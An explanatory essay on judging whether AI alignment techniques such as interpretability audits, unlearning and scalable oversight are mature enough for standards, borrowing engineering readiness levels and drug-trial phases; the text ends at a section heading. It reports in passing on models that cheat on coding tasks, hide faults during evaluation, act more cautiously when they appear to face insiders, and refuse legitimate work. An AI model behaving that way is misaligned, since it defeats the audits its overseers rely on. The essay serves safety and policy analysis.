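# Judging when an alignment technique is mature enough to standardize

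## What is being judged and what standardizing would mean

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. An alignment technique is a method for doing this, or for checking whether a system does it. Most of these techniques are still at the research stage, but governments and AI companies are writing safety standards, so somebody has to decide whether a given technique is mature enough to include. A technique is mature to the extent that evidence shows it does its stated job under the conditions where people will rely on it.

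Suppose a regulator wants developers to check every new model before release for hidden misalignment, meaning aims or habits that the developer did not intend and ordinary testing does not reveal. The rule has to specify what developers must do. Which method could the regulator name?

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, committing to monitor the alignment of their models and to have outside auditors assess whether the monitoring works. They have since agreed to hire those auditors by the end of December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord sets no testing method or auditor qualifications, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out, though it raises the possibility of turning the commitments into law. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with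 frontier AI development?*, found that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, so the auditors have no agreed method to adopt.

People who want binding rules face the same gap. In 2025, Dario Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* against legally requiring companies to scan a model's internal workings, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do." Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company that does a good deal of this scanning itself. A year later, his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory third-party testing of powerful models for four risks, including loss of control of AI systems. The essay names no method for that test.

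### Three techniques

An interpretability audit searches for hidden faults in a model by examining its internal computations as well as its answers. The auditors have access to the model, including its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. They question the model as a user would and use software to find patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. They can turn one of these patterns up or down and see how the answers change. They then report either a list of suspected faults with the evidence for each, or that they found none.

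Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has particular knowledge or abilities. The developer collects material that represents what the model should lose (such as texts on making a pathogen more dangerous) and usually material that represents what it should keep, then adjusts the weights until the model does badly on the first and about as well as before on the second. The result is an altered model, along with test scores from before and after. Saying that a model has unlearned something is a stronger claim than saying it has learned to refuse, because a model that refuses may still have the knowledge.

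Scalable oversight covers methods that let a weaker judge, such as a person or a smaller AI model, supervise a more capable system. The judge receives an answer it could not check unaided, plus some help, such as a critique by another AI system or a debate between two systems arguing opposite sides. Developers can use the judge's verdict to accept or reject the answer, or they can feed thousands of verdicts back into training as a signal of what to reward.

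Unlearning shapes a model, an interpretability audit inspects one, and scalable oversight can do either. Shaping and inspection fail in different ways. Amodei compares inspecting a model to a medical scan, which a doctor does before prescribing a drug and again afterward to see how the treatment is going. If the drug does nothing, the second scan can show that the disease is still there, but if the first scan misses the disease, nobody prescribes anything. Similarly, a failed shaping technique leaves a fault that an inspection can still find, while a failed inspection gives people a reason to stop looking. A law that requires an unreliable inspection could therefore be worse than no law, at least if people relax their other precautions when a model passes the inspection.

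Shaping techniques have a limitation too. The only way to find out whether unlearning worked is to test the altered model for what it was supposed to unlearn, so the case for unlearning can't be stronger than the case for those tests.

### A working technique, a safe model and a useful rule

"Is this technique good enough?" can mean at least three things: whether the technique works, whether a particular model is safe, or whether a rule requiring the technique would improve matters. Evidence that answers one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

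Suppose an interpretability audit flags 90% of faulty models (its detection rate) and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones (its false alarm rate). These numbers are invented, but an audit that achieved them would be very good. If 100 of 1,000 models are faulty, the audit passes 10 faulty models and 855 sound ones, so about 1.2% of the models that pass are faulty. If 500 are faulty, it passes 50 faulty models and 475 sound ones, and the figure rises to about 9.5%. The audit is equally good in both cases, but a pass leaves roughly eight times the risk in the second because faults were more common to begin with. Nobody knows how common hidden misalignment is.

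Even this calculation makes the audit look better than it is, because it covers only the kind of fault the auditors were looking for. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes alignment as a problem of showing absence, in which the developer has to justify the claim that something will not happen, including under conditions no one tested. The possible inputs to a capable model are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can prove such a claim. Navaie proposes a code of practice that makes safety research easier to check and challenge, without certifying any system as safe. The paper compares this to clinical trials, which also cannot cover every patient but still make claims about treatments much more reliable.

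Safety also depends on where the model is used. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that an AI model is usually one component of a larger system of software, operators and procedures, and that an error rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. A mature technique can pass a model that is unsafe for its intended use. A model can also be safe when nobody has a mature way to show it.

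Whether a rule would help depends on people and companies as much as on models. If every serious developer already runs a given audit, requiring it adds only paperwork. The audit might also take up staff who would otherwise have done something better. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, treats writing a standard as an intervention to be evaluated separately from any test of an AI system. Evaluators would take measurements before and after the standard is introduced, and compare the people or firms it affects with a similar group it does not. This is hard to arrange when AI itself is changing throughout the study. Lane found no shared method for measuring how well standards promote innovation and trust, and offered only a sketch of one.

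Amodei's 2026 essay gives a practical reason for keeping this question separate. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 people could see the broad risks from AI but did not yet know the best tests for them. An early law could therefore easily have created low-value compliance work and missed the most important dangers, even if every company had obeyed it.

### From a published method to a legal duty

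A technique usually starts as a published method that one team has shown worked on the models they tried. It becomes shared practice when other teams adopt it. O’Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, writing while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, described what usually happens next in the United States. Informal networks of industry experts settle on best practices, and private standards bodies turn some of these into standards through a formal consensus process. Lawmakers may then incorporate a standard by reference, meaning the law cites the document instead of setting out the technical detail.

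*A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the international standards bodies' definition of a standard: a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Writing a standard takes a while. In a pilot project meant to speed this up, NIST collects views on a topic, releases a concept paper, drafts a text, and revises it over further rounds of comment before submitting it to a standards body, where the formal process begins.

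Citation in law gives a standard legal effect. Bisconti and Galisai explain that in the EU, a company that follows a standard cited in the Official Journal can claim a presumption of conformity with the matching legal requirement. The company must still obey the law, but it no longer has to prove from scratch that its own approach is adequate. A mandate leaves companies less choice because it legally requires them to use a technique or pass a test.

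These steps do not always come in order. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the EU often passes a broadly worded law first and leaves standards bodies to fill in the detail. A legal duty can then exist before anyone has a good method for meeting it.

Each step calls for stronger evidence than the last, mostly because each one removes a protection against a bad method. Readers can ignore a published paper, so a single convincing demonstration is enough to justify publication. Once a method is shared practice, laboratories spend money on it and forgo other work, so they need to know that it works for people other than its inventors. A voluntary standard reaches companies that took no part in developing the method and may not be able to judge it, so it has to work for someone who has only the written instructions. Once the standard is cited in law, an assessor has less reason to ask whether the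 method is any good, so there must be evidence that passing the test corresponds to meeting the legal requirement. A mandate also binds developers who have found something better, so justifying it takes both evidence that the technique works and reason to think that requiring it of everyone is better than leaving them free to choose.

NIST warned in its plan that a standard that gets ahead of the science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent." The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standard-setting in the United States, has a checklist for this problem. *Standardization Readiness* (2024) covers the technology, the market and the community of likely users. The technology criteria include whether experts agree on which properties to measure and whether there is a proven science for measuring them, which is probably the hardest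 criterion for alignment techniques to meet.

Most AI standards have avoided the difficulty by addressing process. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), current standards deal almost exclusively with how a company builds and governs a system, rather than with what the system can demonstrably do. A process standard can require a developer to look for hidden faults without anyone having to vouch for a method of finding them.

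In its plan, NIST tried to sort AI topics by readiness. It put terminology and some testing methods in the top tier, as urgently needed and ready. It put interpretability in the bottom tier, as needing significant foundational work, but it meant techniques that help people understand a system's outputs, not audits for hidden faults. On a topic closer to alignment, NIST wrote that measuring how effective and robust a safety intervention is might need more research before anyone could standardize it. NIST sorted the topics by qualitative judgment and acknowledged that the field needed a more rigorous way to evaluate readiness. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) is a reissue of the plan with only minor editorial changes. Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards, said in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards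 Keep Up* that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate older predictive systems.

A field can also standardize gradually. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a long list of guidelines, and institutions could later make a few of them compulsory, such as registering a study's design in advance. The precedent is the TOP guidelines on openness in research, which a committee proposed in 2015 and thousands of journals and organizations adopted. A substantially revised version followed ten years later, in 2025, which is a long time in AI.

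### What a maturity judgment has to establish

The technique first needs a stated claim that is specific enough to be proved wrong. A sceptic could check a claim like "given full access to the weights, this audit flags at least nine in ten language models that have learned to cheat on coding tasks, and wrongly flags at most one sound model in twenty." "This audit finds hidden misalignment" is too vague to test. A regulator also needs a precise claim in order to write down what a company must do.

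A technique must also be judged on validity, or whether it measures what people take it to measure. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, ask auditors to protect two forms of it. Construct validity means that a test captures the property it is named after, and ecological validity means that its results carry over to real use. Ecological validity is in some doubt. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. An auditor who appears to be an insider may therefore see more cautious behavior than ordinary users do.

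Bisconti and Galisai note that standardization depends on methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results, but AI models can give different outputs to the same input. They suggest defining repeatability as stability of the measured property. Laboratories would fix the conditions for a baseline measurement, vary them in controlled ways, and report how much the result changes. Navaie coded ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence for an exact rate (the 95% confidence interval runs up to 27.8%), but they suggest that independent checking is not the norm in alignment research.

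A mature technique should also resist attack. Tests of most products only have to account for accidents, but here a malicious user may try to recover what unlearning removed, and a company in a hurry may tune its model to the test. The model may also hide a fault during evaluation, and Navaie warns that an apparent pass could then be a product of the deception. If a technique works only when nobody is trying to defeat it, its results are weak evidence about hidden misalignment.

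It must also stay valid on stronger models, because a rule will usually govern models newer than those in the research. The Transluce work contains a small example of how this can fail. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized who they were talking to, so a reader could catch it. The laboratory's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that in newer models "that's actually no longer visible."

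Finally, an outsider has to be able to run the test. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and judge the top two not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. At the lower levels auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception by the company. An interpretability audit needs a model's weights, which companies guard closely, so a regulator might be unable to run one even if it works well for the company that built the model. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require developers to supply a ready-made testing environment in which a third party can rerun the tests and record any departure from the original setup.

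## Readiness levels borrowed from engineering

NIST wanted a more rigorous way to judge whether an AI topic is ready for a standard. Engineers have long judged other technologies by technology readiness level (TRL), a grade from 1 to 9 for how far developers have proven that a technology works. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) traces the scale to NASA in the 1970s, where researchers and mission planners disagreed about what counted as proof that a technology was ready. NASA published the nine-level version in 1995. The US Department of Defense began requiring it for new procurement programs in 2001, and oil companies, aircraft makers and electronics firms have since adopted it.

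### What each level requires

A technology moves up the scale as people test more complete versions of it in more realistic conditions. The table below condenses the evidence listed in the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

| Level | What developers must show |
|---|---|
| 1 | Published research identifies the principles behind the technology |
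| 2 | A study describes a specific application and analyzes whether it could work |
| 3 | Laboratory tests show that the critical function works |
| 4 | The basic components work together in a laboratory. For software, a standalone prototype solves a synthetic full-scale problem or handles fully representative data |
| 5 | The components work in a "relevant environment" |
| 6 | A prototype close to the final design works in a relevant environment, and testers understand how that differs from real operation |
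| 7 | A prototype works in the operational environment, where testers measure its critical properties against requirements |
| 8 | The finished system works across the full range of expected conditions |
| 9 | The finished system has succeeded in actual use |

Most of the difficulty lies between levels 4 and 7. GAO defines a relevant environment as one that "simulates both the most important and most stressing aspects of the operational environment." This environment can be inside a laboratory. Assessors must identify which features of real use might make the technology fail, then check that the test included them.

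GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) illustrates readiness levels with an imaginary aircraft radio. The radio reaches level 5 when engineers wire hand-built versions of its basic parts together on plywood and test them. It reaches level 6 when a generic model works in a laboratory. For level 7, the parts must sit in a case resembling the final design and work aboard a stand-in for the intended aircraft. At level 8, the finished radio works in the real cockpit alongside the other equipment, and at level 9 it has performed successfully on several test missions.

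GAO accepts level 6 for space technology, rather than the level 7 it would otherwise want, because testing in orbit before launch is usually impractical.

### How a formal assessment works

In a formal readiness assessment, a team of experts independent of the project, typically three to five people, assigns the grades. Before looking at results, the team and the project's managers agree on the definitions, the kinds of evidence that will count, and how to handle dissent.

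They then list the critical technologies. A technology is critical if the larger system needs it to meet requirements and it is either new or used in a new way. Mistakes in this list can undermine the rest of the assessment. When GAO reviewed the US Navy's 2015 assessment of its Columbia class submarines, it found that the Navy had left several technologies off the list and so understated the program's risk.

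For each technology on the list, the team interviews the people who ran the tests and checks what they tested, under what conditions, and whether they repeated the tests often enough for statistical significance. The team can assign a grade, ask for more evidence, or conclude that the evidence doesn't support any grade. Its report cites the evidence and includes any dissenting views, and managers respond in writing.

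Readiness grades are valid only for a limited time. GAO found no standard length, but its experts put it at one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. Grades can also fall when further testing shows that a technology is less mature than people had thought, as happened on one weather satellite program.

### Whether grades predict results

The best-known evidence is GAO's 1999 study of 23 technologies. GAO asked each technology's managers to grade its readiness when it entered product development, and the grades ran from 2 to 9. The cost and schedule table covers only 13 of the technologies, in four products. The 2020 guide reprints the same figures.

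| Product | Grades at launch | Cost growth | Schedule delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armor submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

The way GAO gathered this evidence weakens it. The managers graded their own technologies in hindsight, and a manager whose project had gone badly may well remember the technology as less mature than it was. GAO also chose the commercial firms because they were known for success. In the table, both products with low grades are military and both with high grades are commercial, so differences between weapons programs and private companies could explain the whole pattern. GAO notes that the Comanche's overruns had many causes, including changes to its funding and scope.

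Some of the study's other evidence is more persuasive. Two military programs, an attack submarine and an amphibious vehicle, used more mature technologies and were still within 15% of their cost and schedule estimates, although both were at an early stage. In the Comanche helicopter program, the engine and rotor entered at level 5 and caused few problems. The avionics and infrared sensor entered at level 3, had not passed level 5 about ten years later, and contributed to the overruns. The difference between military and commercial projects can't explain that contrast, because all four technologies belonged to the same program, but four is a small sample.

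Larger studies support this, with one exception. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US defense programs in which those at level 7 or higher at the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget. The rest averaged 32% growth in development costs and a 20-month delay. Another study, of 37 weapon systems, found that guidance on technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on schedule overruns. But a third found no significant correlation between conducting a formal assessment and either better systems or better program performance. A regulator who requires an assessment might therefore still not get a mature technique.

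All of this research measures cost, delay or general program performance. Overruns are easy to notice, whereas the most important failure in an interpretability audit is a fault that the auditors don't find. The weapons studies are decent evidence that immature technology causes trouble for projects, but they don't test whether a highly graded detection method will catch what it should.

### Versions of the scale for AI

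*Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapts the scale to systems that learn from data. It adds a level 0 for pure theory. Researchers work with sample data at level 1 and simulated test conditions at level 2, write sturdier code at level 3, and must use real data from the intended application by level 4. At level 5 they hand the work to a product team, which brings the code up to product quality at level 6, integrates it with other systems at level 7 and tests the final form at level 8. Level 9 is deployment with continuous monitoring. Each level ends with a review, and the panel grows from a single research lead at level 0 to representatives of everyone with a stake in the product at level 8.

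The version by Lavin and colleagues also provides for moving technologies back down the scale. If a team changes any component of a deployed system, that component has to return to level 7 or earlier. The paper's worked cases, including medical imaging and computer vision, show that teams can use the scale but not that it improves results.

A broad claim needs more evidence than a narrow one. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) builds this into a combined readiness scale for AI. It draws on work for the European Commission that found that only narrow AI applications reach high readiness. The scale requires assessors to grade a technology against the scope its developers claim. The same experiments could therefore earn an audit a respectable grade for the claim that it "flags models that cheat on coding tasks" and a poor one for the claim that it "finds hidden misalignment."

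In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that a military AI system could reach readiness level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They add five gates that a system must pass before full deployment: alignment, justified confidence (enough test evidence to warrant trust), governance, data readiness and human readiness. To pass the alignment gate, a system must act in line with its commanders' goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement. Browne and Bailey concede that complete assurance is "arguably impossible," so they suggest that a system pass if extensive testing across many scenarios finds no violation of specified constraints, such as taking or recommending a forbidden action.

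The framework was designed for narrow systems under human supervision, such as software that recognizes targets or plans routes. A more general system has far more ways to go wrong. The alignment gate also depends on a trustworthy test of alignment, and the maturity of such tests is in question here. In earlier work, Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024) applied the same five criteria to hypothetical systems and found that many with high TRLs fell short. Because the systems were hypothetical, this shows that the two kinds of grade can differ, but not how often they do.

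A whole field can also be graded. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, did this in 2024 for model evaluations (tests of what AI models can do or tend to do). Its *We need a Science of Evals* describes three stages, using aviation as the parallel. In a nascent field, people are still defining terms and trying out methods, as aviators were in the early 1900s. A maturing field, like aviation between about 1920 and 1950, has informal norms that can't yet support comprehensive laws. A mature field, like aviation after about 1960, has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence. It is "ready for law" because people widely agree on the techniques and on what should follow from each result.

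Apollo lists questions that a mature field should be able to answer, such as what exactly a test measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, whether repeated runs agree, and how well results on today's systems predict the behavior of future ones. Apollo judged evaluations to be nascent, citing research in which small changes to prompt formatting moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

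In the comments, one reader objected to the aviation parallel because an aircraft maker has to show that a plane can safely fly a certain distance, while evaluators often have to put an upper limit on what a model could do under any prompting. No number of successful flights would establish such a limit. The objection is sound, but aviation can still illustrate how agreement on methods develops.

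### Grading an interpretability audit

In a hypothetical example, an audit is meant to catch nine in ten models that cheat on coding tasks, with at most one false alarm in twenty sound models. Its developers trained 20 full-size models to cheat and prepared 20 similar models without the fault. Outside auditors, who didn't know which were which, flagged 18 of the cheating models and one sound one. An AI company then used the audit on a new model before release and found a suspected fault, which engineers fixed. A real audit with these results would have a strong record.

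Levels 1 and 2 are easy to reach. Level 1 requires published research showing that patterns of activity inside a model correspond to recognizable concepts, and level 2 requires a paper proposing to look for the patterns that accompany cheating. For level 3, an experiment on one small model might show that such a pattern appears when the model cheats but not when it solves the task honestly.

At level 4, the whole procedure has to work in the laboratory, from the first questions to the verdict. The trial on 40 models meets this requirement, because GAO's criteria for software at this level allow a synthetic problem if it is full-scale.

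Two careful assessors could start to disagree at level 5. A generous assessor might think that audits are hard mainly because models are very large and auditors don't know what they will find. The trial reproduced both difficulties, so this assessor would say it took place in a relevant environment. The auditors also ran the complete procedure in nearly final form, so this assessor would give the audit a 6.

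A strict assessor would point out that the developers introduced the cheating on purpose. Cheating that emerges by accident in ordinary training might leave a fainter or different trace, and a model might also conceal it. If those are the most stressing aspects of a real audit, the trial left them out and the grade stays at 4. The strict and generous assessors agree on the facts of the trial but disagree about which conditions make a real audit difficult, which GAO's definition leaves to judgment.

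Neither should award a 7, even though a company has used the audit on a real product. Level 7 requires measuring critical properties in operation, and the critical property here is the detection rate. Nobody knows how many faults the audit missed in the company's model. The company could partly measure the detection rate by secretly mixing deliberately faulty models in with the ones it sends to its auditors. This would test the auditors under working conditions, but only on planted faults.

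Level 8 would require a finished procedure that works across the range of models and companies the standard covers. Level 9 would require a record of success in use, but an audit's success is hard to recognize, because a model that passes and shows no problems may be sound or may have a fault that hasn't appeared yet.

### Where the analogy strains

A spacecraft part faces much the same conditions from one mission to the next, but an audit's environment is the model it examines, which developers keep replacing. Under NASA's guidance, as Olechowski and colleagues explain, only an identical unit in an identical configuration and environment keeps its level 9. An identical unit in a new configuration drops to level 5, even if the environment is the same. If a new model counts as a new environment, an audit would lose its top grade with every major release. Grades would then last six months at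 most, and assessors might barely finish before they had to start again.

Somebody has to decide which changes to a model matter that much, since surely not all of them do. NASA hasn't settled this even for hardware. One of its staff told the interviewers that it was still considering whether replacing a single part should lower a whole vehicle's grade. The decision is harder for AI models because a developer can list the changes to the training process without knowing how they affected the model's internal workings.

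The scale partly accounts for adversaries. For information technology, GAO includes the nature of the cyber adversary and its methods of attack in the description of the test environment. But the grade alone doesn't show whether the testers faced a determined attacker, a half-hearted one or none. In an audit, the adversary may be the model itself. Attackers can also study a technique after it has been graded and find a way around it.

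A system's grade can differ from those of its parts. GAO and Lavin and colleagues both follow the usual rule, which is to give the system the grade of its lowest-graded part. An audit that uses pattern-finding software at level 6 but depends on a human interpretation step at level 3 would therefore be at level 3. This precaution is sensible but crude. An engineering manager at the oil company BP described how a few untested valves could put an entire blowout preventer at level 3 and alarm senior management, even though a quick pressure test would raise the valves to level 5. The rule can also be too lenient, because parts with high grades may not work together. Engineers at John Deere tried a published formula for calculating a whole system's readiness but gave up when the mathematics didn't work.

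An audit is one part of a company's release process, and even a level 9 audit would achieve little if nobody at the company can delay a release because of what it finds. In GAO's more successful cases from 1999, product managers had the authority to turn a technology down. Ford's Jaguar team rejected a night vision system at level 8 because it cost too much. The Comanche's requirements, by contrast, mandated advanced sensors and avionics that weren't ready.

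### How the scale fails in practice, and why people keep it

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed employees at seven organizations, including NASA, Google and the defense company Raytheon, and identified 15 recurring problems, some of which concern the grades themselves. A manager at John Deere said that whoever favors a technology inevitably grades it higher than others do. At the aircraft maker Bombardier, reviewers who had all read the same definition disagreed over whether it required a physical test or a simulation. Divisions of the power company Alstom used at least three versions of the scale.

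Technologies often miss the required grade, which raises the problem of whether to allow exceptions. At BP, a waiver needed 15 signatures. The Department of Defense also had a formal waiver process, but the researchers found none at the other organizations they interviewed. Anyone who writes a minimum grade into a standard for alignment techniques would need to decide in advance who can grant exceptions and on what grounds.

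Interviews like these show what kinds of problems people run into, but not how common each one is. *Technology readiness levels* (Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues, 2020) reports a follow-up survey that asked users of the scale to rank the 15 problems. Problems with complex systems, such as how parts fit together, ranked as the most critical. That is a bad sign for AI, where the technique, the model and the company's procedures all affect the result.

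Definitions of readiness levels already vary within medical AI. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* assigns level 4 to a model tested on past patients' records, while *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* accepts testing on clinical data as enough for level 5. Assessors also treat missing information differently. The deep brain stimulation reviewers chose the lower of two adjacent levels when they couldn't tell which applied, whereas Vasquez and colleagues lower a grade only when there is positive evidence of a gap. Choosing the lower level is better for safety techniques, because the other rule rewards developers for leaving out their weak points.

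Defenders of the scale can grant most of this and still argue that a coarse shared scale is better than none. Olechowski and colleagues found that organizations value it as a common language, especially when a research group hands a technology to the people who will build the product. GAO reported in 2010 that, without standard benchmarks or terms for maturity, the US Department of Energy couldn't tell policymakers how far two key technologies for cutting power plant emissions had progressed. Congress therefore had to oversee the spending without that information.

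The reply is convincing when a grade comes with its evidence, the scope of the claim and the models tested. It is much weaker when a bare number triggers a legal duty, because the people with the most to gain from a high grade are often the ones who know the technology best. In the invented audit, a regulator would learn little from hearing only "level 6" or only "level 4", but after reading both assessors' reasons would know to ask next for a trial on models whose faults arose in ordinary training.

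## Trial phases borrowed from medicine

Unlike readiness levels, which describe how realistic a test was, clinical trials require a comparison with what would have happened without the treatment. A new drug goes through a series of trials, and most drop out along the way. Several AI researchers have suggested borrowing parts of this system.

### What happens in each phase

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application contains animal results, manufacturing details and a written plan for the trial. The FDA has 30 days to review it and can order the company to wait or stop if, for instance, the trial would put participants at unreasonable risk.

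In phase 1, as the FDA's *Step 3* explains, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find out what dose people can tolerate and what the immediate side effects are. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred people with the disease and look for the first signs that it works, although these trials are too small to show that it does. In phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. A company needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before it applies to sell the drug. In phase 4, after approval, researchers watch for harms that are too rare or too slow to appear in the earlier trials.

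In a well-run phase 3 trial, researchers randomly choose which patients get the drug, so the groups should differ only in their treatment. Neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who got what. The researchers also publish their main measure and planned analysis before they see any data. This preregistration makes it harder to pick whichever measure happens to favor the drug.

*Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a report for the US health department, estimates how long each step of developing a drug takes and how many drugs pass it.

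| Step | Average patients per trial | Average length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | None | 31 months | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 51 | 28 months | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | 235 | 34 months | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | 630 | 38 months | 65.5% |
| FDA review | None | 16 months | 88.3% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives 8.5%, the share of candidates that get from the laboratory to the market. FDA's guide has similar figures for the first two phases (about 70% and 33%) but a figure of only 25 to 30% for phase 3. The table is probably more reliable, because Sertkaya and Berger took their figures from published studies and counted FDA's review as a separate step. Developers decide whether to continue, so they may drop some candidates for commercial reasons.

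Drugs fail most often in phase 2, the first test of whether they work against the disease. Nearly two-thirds of the drugs that reach it go no further. About a third of the rest then fail in phase 3, despite promising early results. Alignment techniques may fail at different rates, but much of the evidence for them is similarly early and promising.

### A phased program for an alignment technique

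The program below is an illustration, although parts of it resemble published proposals. Suppose a developer has a training method meant to stop models from cheating on coding tasks.

In phase 1, the developer would apply the method to small models deliberately trained to cheat (model organisms). It would vary how strongly it applied the method, much as a drug trial varies the dose, and check for side effects such as worse code or refusals of legitimate work. The developer would abandon the method if no strength reduced cheating while keeping side effects tolerable, or if the models stopped cheating only on the tasks used in training.

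Outsiders would run phase 2. They would receive a mix of treated and untreated models, without knowing which were which, and try to make them cheat on tasks the inventors had never seen. They would also train the models further on ordinary data to see whether the effect lasted. If treated models cheated about as often as untreated ones, or went back to cheating after a little more training, the method would not advance to the next phase.

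Alignment midtraining might have stopped at this phase. Midtraining comes after a model's initial training on large amounts of text and before the final tuning that makes it a usable assistant. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that it could improve on an existing training process in favorable conditions. But the benefits carried over inconsistently to behavior that the researchers couldn't demonstrate explicitly, and small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override them. Developers should expect to face both problems in practice. The evidence against midtraining is also preliminary, since the main experiments used one fairly simple setting and most conditions had a single training run.

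For phase 3, the developer would copy a production model partway through training and randomly choose which copies receive the method. The others would get the developer's current best practice. Before the trial, the developer would publish the main measure, the smallest reduction in cheating that would count as success, and the side effects that would outweigh the benefit. Graders wouldn't know which copies they were scoring. The method would fail if the reduction fell short of the published figure, or if the treated copies merely hid their cheating better. For an interpretability audit, the trial would compare auditors who have the new tool with auditors who don't.

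In phase 4, the developer would monitor the released model and outsiders would collect reports of failures. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. A US database of adverse events helped reveal that a COVID-19 vaccine could cause inflammation of the heart muscle, which led to a warning and different dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17. The developer would withdraw the training method if cheating returned in real use or if the method stopped working on a new model.

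*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something close to this last phase, in which outside evaluators would examine models during training, before release and in use. The evaluators would also judge whether current alignment techniques are likely to keep working on more capable models in the near future. Drug regulators don't have to make a similar judgment, because human biology changes little from one generation of patients to the next.

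### Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

Phase 3 trials are slow largely because the outcomes that matter take a long time to observe. Researchers may need years to learn whether a cancer drug prolongs life, but they can see much sooner whether it shrinks tumors. Tumor size can therefore serve as a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement used in place of the outcome that matters.

FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 for drugs with this kind of evidence, in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis, according to FDA's *Project Confirm*. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition that lacks good treatments once the company shows an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit." FDA's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) lists the terms of this approval. The company must run a confirmatory trial to check the clinical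 benefit, and FDA can insist that the trial start before approval. The drug's label must state the uncertainty. FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently.

By 1992, doctors already had a bad experience to learn from. Some patients have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and many doctors expected that suppressing these would prevent sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them well. In *Deadly Medicines and Organised Crime*, Gøtzsche writes that doctors used such drugs widely because recordings of the heart's electrical activity showed this effect, and that the FDA gave in to company pressure despite serious safety concerns. The book is polemical, but the results of the trial that followed are clear.

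The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomized only patients whose extra heartbeats a drug could suppress, so the surrogate measure, suppression of those beats, looked good in everyone who took part. Researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in 1989 because too many patients were dying. In the final count reported by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of 10 months, against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the extra beats as intended.

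Requiring confirmatory trials has helped, but slowly. FDA granted accelerated approval to about 300 drugs between 1992 and 2021, according to the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body. The National Academies also recorded concerns about late trials and slow withdrawals. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, described four cancer drugs that missed their survival targets in confirmatory trials. One of them, Tecentriq, missed its target in 2017 in a trial for advanced bladder cancer. FDA accepted a second trial in its place, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug for that use before the second trial had reported survival results.

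Pharmacy Times (2025) puts the share reaching full approval at 54%, though some of the rest are still in trials. According to RAPS, the FDA defends the program by saying that it allows some uncertainty so that people with life-threatening diseases get access faster.

### Why benchmark scores are surrogates

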